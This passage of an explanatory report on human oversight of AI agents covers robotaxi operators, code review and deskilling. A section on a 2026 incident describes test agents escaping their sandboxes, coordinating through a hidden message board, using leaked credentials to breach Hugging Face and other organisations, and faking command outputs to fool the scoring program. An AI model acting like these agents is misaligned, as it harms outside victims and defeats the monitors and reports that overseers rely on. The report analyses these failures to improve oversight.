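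California went further with rules that its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026. A background paper for the California State Assembly (2026) calls them the department's most significant update since 2018. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists licensing, permit and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants. The Robot Report, a trade publication, reports that a remote operator must respond within 30 seconds when police or other first responders call. Because this deadline applies to every call, a company needs enough operators for its busiest minutes. It could meet an average response time with far fewer.

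### When developers write twice as much code

Agents that write software put a similar load on the people who review their work. In the field study *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used a medium-sized software company's records to track the work of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told staff to double, within a year, the number of pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) that each engineer merged into the company's code.

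They reached the target in the tenth month. Average output per active developer rose from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-written. The number of active developers also rose, so the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

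The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Applying those shares to the growth in volume shows roughly what happened to every 100 changes' worth of earlier work:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
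| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total changes | 100 | 310 |

People reviewed more code, but the amount of code grew faster. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment. Automated reviewers took on much of the remaining work, and the share of changes they reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

Reviewers may read a change carefully and approve it without commenting, so the missing comments don't prove neglect. Reviewers also don't seem to have given AI-written code less scrutiny. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, those labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review. They received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to merging. The shortage of reviewers seems to have affected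 all the code, whether or not it was labelled as AI-written.

*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that contributors and maintainers closed most changes made jointly by people and AI without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the human review rate for changes without traceable AI use stayed near 80 per cent in open-source AI projects at 224 organizations. The rate for AI changes was typically eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. For people operating fleets of agents, however, the rate fell below 30 per cent. The same group's rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so agents can't explain the whole difference.

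### Why flat merge and revert rates prove little

The company that He and colleagues studied saw no obvious damage. Developers merged 85 per cent of their changes, down slightly from 91, and the share of changes that reversed earlier ones declined a little. These figures don't show that the old reviews were unnecessary. Suppose developers submit 1,000 changes, 50 of which are faulty.

| | Careful review | Hasty review |
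|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes stopped | 30 | 10 |
| Faulty changes merged | 20 | 40 |
| Merged faults that someone notices and reverts | 10 | 10 |
| Faults left in the code | 10 | 30 |
| Merge rate | 97% | 99% |
| Reverts as a share of merged changes | 1.0% | 1.0% |

In the example, hasty review leaves three times as many faults in the merged code as careful review does, yet the merge rate barely changes and the revert rate stays the same. The merge rate partly measures how strict the reviewers are, so it can't show whether they are strict enough. A faulty change is reverted only if somebody notices the fault, which becomes less likely as fewer people read the code. People in the example later notice half of the merged faults under careful review but only a quarter under hasty review.

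The real data include a warning sign of this kind. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes. They could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. However, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature. He and colleagues seem right to conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but that slower damage, such as security holes or code that becomes harder to maintain, can't be ruled out. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with no limit on what developers could spend on the tools, so its doubling of output may not be typical.

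### What review costs

As agents become cheaper to run, human review can become the largest part of their cost. In a Business Times opinion piece, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate for one bank's customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the agent's variable running costs, and model usage made up 20 to 25 per cent. This is a second-hand figure from a software vendor and covers a single use, so the proportions could differ greatly elsewhere. In the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on one coding agent rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, excluding reviewers' time.

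Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a way to decide how much review to use. A company sets a reliability target, finds the cheapest review policy that meets it on past cases, then tests that policy on new ones. They tried this on audits of patient records, in which an agent answers a question, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan, and states how confident it is. Software accepts some answers and sends the rest to a clinician.

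Two agents had almost the same accuracy on their own, 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. To reach a target of 76 per cent, the first needed human review of 39.2 per cent of cases and the second only 29.6 per cent. At 2,000 cases a month and ten minutes per review, choosing the slightly less accurate agent would save 32 hours of review each month, which a buyer who compared only accuracy would miss. But these estimates depend on an assumed model of how human reviewers perform, so a company whose reviewers are more tired than assumed will plan too little review.

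### Sampling, tiers and teams

If people can't review everything, a company can have them review a random sample thoroughly. This is a good way to discover common faults in an agent, but it doesn't reliably stop rare losses. Suppose 20 of the month's 2,000 payments are bad and the manufacturer's auditor traces 100 of the 2,000. She will find one bad payment on average, and has a 36 per cent chance of finding none. But if an update makes the agent attach old orders to 5 per cent of invoices, the chance that her sample contains at least one of them is over 99 per cent.

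Companies can sample the supervisors' work too, and Uber had the recordings it needed to do so. Tesla says it randomly audits how its remote staff handle requests and takes anyone with a gap in knowledge off active duty for coaching. A software company would similarly learn more from reviewing a few code approvals in depth than from counting them.

Dividing staff into tiers reserves the most skilled people for the hardest work. Waymo certifies agents for particular kinds of request and sends collisions and other complex events to a senior team. By the same principle, a company can skip human review of low-risk code changes, as with escalation by risk. He and colleagues advise deciding in advance which changes may skip review and tracking the code that nobody reads. Otherwise the busiest reviewers will make that decision by default, probably based on which changes are easiest to approve.

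Teams help with simultaneous failures because two people are seldom both busy when a system needs help. Under the earlier assumptions, a failure waits 1.4 minutes on average when one person supervises three systems. If two people share six systems, the wait falls to 0.6 minutes with no extra staff. The gain shrinks if they need longer to understand a system they haven't been following. Sharing therefore suits short, self-contained questions like those from Waymo's cars better than payments, where the clerk's knowledge of a supplier helps her spot a forgery. Each case also needs a clear owner, or each person may leave it to the other.

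The manufacturer can reasonably start from the clerk's own workload. Reading 2,000 payments at a minute each takes her 33 hours a month, and phoning about the 116 she stops, at ten minutes a call, takes another 19. At that average, she could supervise three such agents in a 160-hour month with about two hours to spare. Supervising two would leave her a third of her time for busy days, breaks and longer calls.

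## How did supervision perform in the agent incidents of 2026?

A company can lose control of its agents even when its supervisors have plenty of time, if nobody recognizes what a warning means. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of the problem three times in the preceding seven weeks. The case is field evidence about oversight, even though the agents were working on test problems, because the people responsible for them were doing their real jobs and the damage was real.

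### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent worked in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the internet and other agents. The company had disabled some of its usual safeguards because they would have hidden what the models could do. The set included 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. OpenAI later found that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves were among those 198.

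Many of the agents that got stuck tried to cheat. A shared service for installing software let them leave one another messages and reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They used login credentials that people had left exposed online, and in less than 13 hours went from running commands on one part of the company's system to controlling several clusters of servers.

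Nobody could have read all 70,000 messages as they were sent. At ten seconds each, that would take about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks. But a supervisor didn't need to, because the agents were not supposed to be exchanging messages at all.

### Three warnings before the attack

The table shows who noticed what, based on the reports that OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face published.

| Date | What the agents had done | Who noticed, and how | Response |
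|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet | An internal team at OpenAI observed both | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | Taken control of the software service the day before | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to the test | Staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
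| 5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | A monitoring alert led responders to signs of a break-in | OpenAI took the service offline and repaired it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 13 July | Spent two days breaking into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring | Hugging Face cut off access |
| 19 July | Moved on to OpenAI's research infrastructure | OpenAI's security tool raised an alert | Responders began stopping the test five and a half hours later |

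OpenAI's August report shows that people inside the company had seen the message board in May and again in June but did not understand how serious it was. Early news coverage had suggested that OpenAI failed to see what was happening. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, cites Reuters for the claim that employees began to see signs only on the weekend of 18–19 July, after the attack was over.

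OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. One plausible reason is that agents in a hacking test are expected to probe networks, so even an alert supervisor would have had trouble telling whether a network they were probing belonged to the exercise or to the company.

The response on 5 July was more thorough, but it dealt with the software rather than the agents. Responders revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness the agents had used and reported it to the service's maker. Rebuilding the service also happened to wipe the message board. But OpenAI had trained the model that drove the attack while the board and the route to the internet were available. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) dates the start of that training to 11 June, about two weeks after the internal team's observation. On 8 July, a day after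 the tests resumed, agents were back on the internet and had built a new board by another method.

OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August. The technical report says that some of the early warnings "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that they should have. The stronger claim seems right, because by the end of June people at the company had seen agents reach the internet and message one another without permission. This timeline comes from OpenAI itself. METR's investigators spent six days at the company and read the agents' messages, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded its safeguards and its investigation from their review.

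### Two companies with half the picture each

On 5 July, the leaders in charge of OpenAI's response lacked the information they needed. An internal team already had it, and so did the on-call staff who had traced the June alert to the message board. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a run. It doesn't say who had that authority in June, so outsiders can't tell whether the on-call staff could have stopped the test themselves or only recommended it.

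Hugging Face and OpenAI each lacked information they needed. Hugging Face could see the attack and block it, but didn't know whose agents were responsible. It reported the break-in to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI could have shut the agents down, but didn't know they were attacking anyone. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

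The companies linked OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face break-in almost by accident. On 20 July, nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, which was five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

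Hugging Face did better, though it was defending its own systems rather than supervising an agent. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that software using a language model to sort security signals flagged the intrusion by connecting several of them. The attack ran over a weekend. Afterwards the company changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

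Its staff then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The first commercial models they tried refused much of the work because the models' safety rules couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the staff switched to a model they could run on their own machines. Supervisors who plan to rely on AI in an emergency should check beforehand whether it will refuse the work.

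### Five and a half hours

The alert that finally exposed the agents came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. The alert concerned unusual account activity, so staff first had to trace it to the test. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account for themselves. Pausing the test within 30 minutes of the alert would have stopped the agents about two hours before they read the secrets.

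The model kept running after one test was stopped. OpenAI ended all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and found and shut down another saved version from the same family on 29 July. A company can reliably stop an agent only if it knows everywhere the agent is running.

A drop in activity can also be mistaken for a successful intervention. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents took 7,677 actions on 11 July and 3,892 on 12 July, the day before Hugging Face cut them off. METR found that a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, but could not establish why. The published reports do not show that a supervisor ended them.

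### What the agents wrote down

Agents often recorded that they were exceeding their task. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and "could be risky", but mentioned its goal and continued. Another held back until a different agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, which it treated as permission. A few refused to take part. None of this reached a person in time. OpenAI had software that reads agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company had the information, but its supervisors lacked epistemic access to it, which is one of the conditions for effective oversight.

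OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar one. An alert is also only the first step in a response, as the events of 27 June showed.

The records of what agents did may be unreliable. METR found false outputs in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, because agents had learned to make it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. The agents were trying this on a small scale, and their target was the program that scored the test, not human reviewers. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its scoring programs and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding,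 although the transcripts did show the agents preparing the trick. METR also relied on AI to read most of the material and warns that it may have missed better-hidden cases.

### Breaches that took months to surface

Other incidents took longer to come to light. On 18 June, OpenAI's agents gained access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident. For at least 44 of those days, nobody at OpenAI knew about it, which was a failure of detection. OpenAI then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. It may have spent some of that time establishing what had happened, but a government can't protect itself against the consequences of a breach it doesn't know about.

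Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had also broken into outside systems during testing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reported that the breaches went back to April and that the company had set up the tests incorrectly. Anthropic therefore disclosed the earliest breach three or four months after it happened, but may have detected it sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that Meta made a similar admission in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The timing suggests that one company's disclosure may prompt others to search their own records or publish what they already know.

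In these cases, a supervisor who trusted the description of the test would have had little reason to look for victims outside it. The same mistake could happen at the manufacturer if the finance manager believed, without anyone having checked, that a trial version of the payment agent was not connected to the bank.

### A maintainer who refused

In one case, a person stopped the harm. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project, and the project's maintainer rejected it. Maintainers decide which outside contributions enter a project, so this one was in the loop, with the code available to read and the authority to refuse it. At OpenAI, by contrast, nobody had to approve an agent's first step outside its sandbox, so people had to notice the problem and then interrupt the agent.

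One refusal doesn't show whether maintainers usually catch malicious code, since other people may accept similar contributions. Successes like this one also rarely become public. A clerk who stops a forged invoice has no reason to announce it, whereas a company whose agents break into somebody else's servers may have to explain itself. The known incidents are therefore mostly cases in which supervision failed, and they can't be used to estimate how often it succeeds.

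These incidents don't give a reliable count of failures either. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. According to the report, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the most serious ones. That would make the causes clearer, but the logs would still omit any incident that nobody noticed.

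### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused one stage of training for its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. When it published its reports on 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now requires software to monitor agents' reasoning in all training and evaluation that gives tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The software also examines sequences of actions, which matters because a note left in a shared folder may look harmless until another agent answers it.

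The most specific change is that OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, the agents kept running when responders were uncertain. The system calls responders at any hour for these alerts. OpenAI is also building tools to halt all tests of a given kind at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

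To reduce the number of situations that need intervention, OpenAI is also training agents to report a broken or impossible task, or to stop safely, instead of looking for a way around it. Reporting or stopping would have helped with the 198 unsolved tasks if the agents had done so. In early experiments after the incident, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when OpenAI gave them the instructions and controls from its public products. These are the company's own preliminary results, on the test where it already knew the problem.

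The 30-minute rule will be hard to maintain if the monitor raises many false alarms, and OpenAI's reports don't give a false-alarm rate. METR says the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. If the monitor wrongly raised a severe alert for one agent in 1,000, a run of 20,000 agents would produce 20 false alarms and up to ten hours of urgent checking. Staff who had been through that a few times would be tempted to dismiss the next alert quickly.

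The rule also might not have changed the decision on 27 June. If it had applied, the on-call staff would have had to pause the test, because they had confirmed that the activity was real and so could not have called the alert false. But the rule applies only to alerts that the system classifies as most severe. If the system had classified the June alert as ordinary behaviour in a hacking test, the staff could have made the same decision.

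## What does supervising do to the supervisor over months?

Supervisors can also change over months of the same work. They may stop believing that the work matters, or lose the skill that qualified them to do it. Either change can weaken oversight even if the agent, the screen and the workload stay the same.

### Eight tutors in one semester

Faas and colleagues spent three months following all eight tutors in a university statistics course whose 159 students used an AI learning assistant every week. Overseeing the assistant was an extra duty for the tutors, who mainly held tutorials and graded exercises. They had to comment on at least five of its anonymized conversations a week. One researcher sat in on 12 weekly staff meetings, and the team held workshops after six and 12 weeks and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

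The study tracked five characteristics of good work, which Faas and colleagues had adapted to oversight from a general model in work psychology:

- Stimulation: the work uses a variety of skills and has a purpose the supervisor cares about.
- Mastery: she understands the AI and her own role, and finds out how well she is doing.
- Autonomy: she can decide how and when to do the work.
- Relations with others: she has contact with colleagues and with the people the system affects.
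- Tolerable load: the demands are manageable, and she knows which tasks are hers and which are the AI's.

Faas and colleagues think badly designed oversight work can cause oversight to fail. A supervisor who is bored or thinks nobody uses her comments may lose the self-control or fitting intentions that Sterz and colleagues list among the conditions for effective oversight.

The tutors had few complaints about autonomy and found the workload manageable. But they called the reviewing "boring" and "like a chore", mostly because of the conversations they had to read. One got "a dopamine hit" from correcting the assistant, while another said the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons" because it did not feel like a tutor's job. As the semester went on, the tutors mentioned the task less and less in their meetings.

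Only one tutor's ratings of mastery rose between weeks 5 and 9, although people usually feel more capable with practice. In the first workshop, seven of the eight tutors were unsure whether their feedback had any effect. They were also unsure what they were aiming for, and one realized that they had objected to something in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. They missed the contact with students that gave the rest of their job meaning. Some had been sharing anonymized conversations with one another through private channels because the software offered no way to discuss them.

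### What the new interface changed

In week 9, Faas and colleagues added five features to the tutors' screen and used the tutors' feedback to revise the assistant's instructions.

| Change | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Choose conversations by features such as length | Most tutors valued the control, and it made the work more stimulating |
| Peer sharing | Show a conversation to the other tutors, with a comment | It created "a sense of community" |
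| Feedback inbox | Receive comments on one's own feedback | Tutors found it useful but wanted comments more often |
| Student messaging | Send a message to the student | Some used it for targeted corrections, but students could not reply |
| Save for later | Set a conversation aside | Tutors discussed it little, though one took saved conversations to colleagues |
| Revised instructions | Make the assistant's explanations shorter and its hints less revealing | Tutors saw that feedback could matter, but the revision happened only once |

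Mastery ratings then rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for the eighth. Ratings of relations with others stayed the same or fell for all but one tutor, even though the tutors praised peer sharing in the workshop. Faas and colleagues suspect the feature made the tutors more aware of the contact they still lacked.

The tutors continued to doubt their impact, with good reason. Their comments changed the assistant only once in three months, because the lecturer wanted to establish the quality of their feedback before letting it change what students saw. This left the tutors with very little of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. A better screen can show supervisors the effects of their work only if the organization allows that work to change the system.

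The screen also didn't show tutors what counted as good behaviour, such as how much of a solution the assistant should give away. Faas and colleagues argue that the teaching team or the system's provider must decide this, because otherwise the decision is left to whichever tutor happens to be reading.

A study of eight people can show that these problems occur in real oversight work and describe them closely, but it is too small for statistical tests, and Faas and colleagues did not attempt any. The tutors had the new features for only about three weeks, and all six changes arrived together near the end of a busy semester, so the study cannot separate their effects. The problems will also differ between jobs. The manufacturer's clerk can see that a payment stops when she presses the button, so she should have less doubt about her impact, but her queue may be just as repetitive.

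### Colonoscopies without the AI

The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres then switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced with those in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

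Before the doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent). After they began using it, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it (22.4 per cent). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed.

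The study covered doctors' work with real patients, but it had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so anything else that changed over those months could have contributed to the fall. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warns against concluding that AI alone caused it. The researchers told The Hospitalist that they had not expected the larger falls in centres with higher starting rates. Chance could produce the same pattern, because a centre that has an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three. In their published reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues call the study hypothesis-generating.

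In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the fall as "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and attend more to other parts, such as checking that they have seen the whole bowel lining. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. That condition is demanding for supervisors, because their job is to notice when the AI is misleading.

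### Has anyone replicated the result?

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a replication. The researchers followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The table shows the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

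| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before. However, when researchers measured their unassisted work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is removed. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to a supervisor who works with an AI system every day.

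The Norwegian study can't rule out a lasting loss either. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The study would also miss a loss confined to polyps smaller than five millimetres. Pedersen and colleagues describe another 2026 study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which unassisted detection held steady over three years of AI use. However, growing experience could have hidden a loss over that time. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

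### A year of treatment plans

Colonoscopy records show how many growths doctors found, but not how their habits changed. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study in a North American hospital system whose cancer specialists had begun using AI to draft radiation treatment plans. Forty-two staff took part in interviews, workshops or sessions in which they thought aloud as they worked. Planning became 15 per cent faster, and the plans improved slightly.

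After a few months, some specialists became uneasy. One experienced doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." A dosimetrist, who designs the plans, had normally drafted three or four by hand but now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's version. By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without the AI, they took longer than they used to.

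Ehsan and colleagues call this "demonstrable deskilling", a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They describe the exercise as informal and give no timings, and most of the other evidence is self-reported. People may misjudge their own skill, particularly after months of discussing whether they are losing it. The evidence for changes in behaviour, such as drafting fewer alternatives, is more convincing because the researchers observed some of these changes directly.

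### How the loss could feed itself

These accounts suggest a loop, which the manufacturer's clerk could enter in four steps:

1. She practises less. Once the agent matches the invoices, she stops matching them herself, much as the dosimetrist drafted fewer plans.
2. She gets less feedback. When she matched invoices by hand, a complaint from a supplier told her that she had made a mistake. If she now accepts a correct match, she never learns whether she would have found it herself.
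3. Her judgment weakens. A physicist in the hospital study said that the AI's suggestions had all started to look right to him, even when they weren't perfect.
4. She relies on the agent more. Another physicist sometimes doubted himself even when he disagreed with the AI. A clerk who trusts her own judgment less will check fewer matches, which leaves her with still less practice.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) describes a similar loop at an accounting firm whose staff had long relied on software to account for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. As they relied on it more, they became less aware of what it was doing, did less to maintain their own skills and checked its output less carefully. Workers and managers can both overlook this loss while the software keeps working. This is a single case, but the office work is much like the clerk's.

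A supervisor's decline can go unnoticed if the agent improves. Suppose the agent makes 20 bad payments a month and the clerk catches 80 per cent of them, missing four. A year later the agent makes ten a month, but she catches 60 per cent, so she still misses four. The company's losses look unchanged. If a new kind of fraud then raises the number of bad payments back to 20, she will miss eight.

No study has followed the same people through the whole loop. The hospital interviews support several of its steps, but the Norwegian results suggest that using AI does not always start it.

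### Where will the next supervisors come from?

The clerk learned to recognize suspicious invoices by matching thousands of ordinary ones. Companies tend to automate such junior work early because it is routine, so her successor will start with a queue that the agent has already processed and may never develop the skill. The manufacturer may not notice the problem until the clerk leaves, because until then it can rely on what she learned before the agent arrived.

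Ehsan and colleagues report that veterans seemed to know when to distrust the AI, while less experienced staff sometimes felt falsely secure even in complex cases. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites research on "never-skilling", or failing to acquire a skill in the first place, in medical education. According to *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026), an Anthropic study by Shen and Tamkin showed that using AI made novice software engineers faster but hindered their skill development.

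The evidence from colonoscopy is again more reassuring. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI and did no worse after losing it than before they had it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later, independent work of six doctors and reported better quality measures among those who had trained with AI. The sample was very small, and the comparison was retrospective.

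The type of assistance may explain the difference. A trainee doctor still moves the camera and examines the bowel, and a marker on the screen immediately shows her something she may have missed. An agent that completes the whole task gives a trainee neither the practice nor the correction. If that explanation is right, the colonoscopy results are weak evidence about people who learn their trade by supervising agents.

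### Has anyone tested the remedies?

The most common proposal for preserving skill is regular practice without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend it for hospitals, along with separate records of how well doctors perform with and without the AI. One of the cancer specialists already made at least one plan a week without the AI, and another had colleagues predict its output before running it. Nobody measured whether these habits preserved the specialists' skill.

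The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that practice alone is enough to maintain skill. Its records from after the AI was introduced include 648 examinations without AI and 734 with it, so the doctors worked unassisted almost half the time. If the fall in detection was real, that practice did not prevent it. Doctors usually don't find out when they overlook a growth, so practice may help only when someone checks the result.

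Under rotation, people would alternate between supervising the system and doing the work themselves. None of these studies tested it. The nearest equivalent is the Norwegian doctors' return to unassisted work, but they had shown no loss of skill, so their case can't show whether a period without AI restores lost skill.

Feedback has a little more support. The tutors' sense of mastery rose after they received comments on their work and saw the assistant change, though other features were added at the same time. In the hospital, Ehsan and colleagues added a display showing who had changed earlier plans, when and why. Specialists said that seeing colleagues overrule the AI made them less likely to follow it blindly and sharpened their own skills. Both studies relied on self-reports and had no comparison group. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* also cites research in which feedback that prompted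 people to reflect on their own thinking led them to hand less of it to AI assistants, but this doesn't show that they kept a skill.

In a 2024 study cited by Faas and colleagues, Passalacqua and colleagues found that trainees learned skills better when they trained with partly automated AI. This finding supports leaving beginners some of the work, though it concerns learning a skill rather than keeping one.

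The manufacturer could combine practice with feedback for a few hours a month. The clerk would match 40 invoices by hand before seeing the agent's answers, then compare her answers with the agent's. At five minutes an invoice, this would take her three hours and 20 minutes. But only 20 in every 2,000 invoices are bad, so a random set of 40 would contain no bad ones in about two months out of three. The company would have to add copies of old forgeries for her to practise on.

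## What can field studies show that simulations cannot?

The manufacturer could also measure the clerk's catch rate by slipping the old forgeries that keep her in practice into her real queue. This would combine simulation with field study, which are usually done separately. In a simulation study, researchers stage the task, the system or the consequences. In a field study, they observe people who supervise a deployed system as part of their real work. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe most work on AI oversight as either theory or controlled experiments with artificial checking tasks. For agents in medicine, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, cite a search that found only seven eligible healthcare studies, most of them exploratory or simulated.

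### What simulations do well

Researchers who stage failures know where they all are, so they can score the supervisor against ground truth, an independent determination of whether each action was right. Dissanayake and colleagues had to plant silent defects themselves to show that confident people missed them. They also recorded participants' gaze, clicks and physiological responses, so they could compare how well participants thought they were overseeing the agent with what participants did and caught.

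In a simulation, researchers can also assign conditions at random, which prevents the most careful people from all choosing the same screen. They can stage failures that would be unethical to cause in real operations. In the drone experiment, every participant's simulated drone crashed on the tenth flight.

### What changes at a real desk

Simulations usually leave out six features of real supervision, and each could change the result.

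*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that half of the displays in a standard laboratory search task contain a target. In the last experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, half of the answers were wrong. Failures are much rarer in ordinary work, so catch rates from such studies probably overstate the share of failures that people would catch there.

Simulations may not show how people behave when their mistakes have real consequences. *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* reports an experiment in which five experienced radiologists read 200 cases and recalled between 18.5 and 34 per cent of them for further tests. The usual rate at a first screening in Australia is about 10 per cent. The radiologists knew that no patient would come back for a needless test. But they may also have expected more cancers than usual, and they lacked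 the earlier images and patient histories they normally use, so the gap can't be attributed to low stakes alone. Low stakes could also lead people to miss problems, because someone approving payments from an imaginary account may not bother to check them.

Field studies can show how competing work affects oversight. Participants in an experiment usually have one job, but the clerk also answers the telephone, and at the end of the quarter payments may arrive faster than she can read them. An experiment with a steady queue would overstate her catch rate in those weeks, when it matters most.

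Field studies can show how months of experience change supervision. Over a year, the clerk learns which mistakes the agent tends to make, which should help her catch them. She may also come to trust the agent too much, lose practice or, like the university tutors, doubt that her work has any effect. A one-hour experiment measures her performance before any of this has happened, and it's hard to say in advance whether the result will overstate or understate how well she supervises later.

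When a manager praises fast clearance, a reviewer risks more by stopping a payment. She will probably stop fewer, which lowers both her catch rate and her false alarms. An experimenter can imitate some of this pressure with a bonus, but a participant's career isn't at stake in an hour-long experiment. Field evidence on pressure is also hard to interpret. When the software company that He and colleagues studied told its developers to double their output, the share of changes that people reviewed fell, but the volume of code and the tools also changed.

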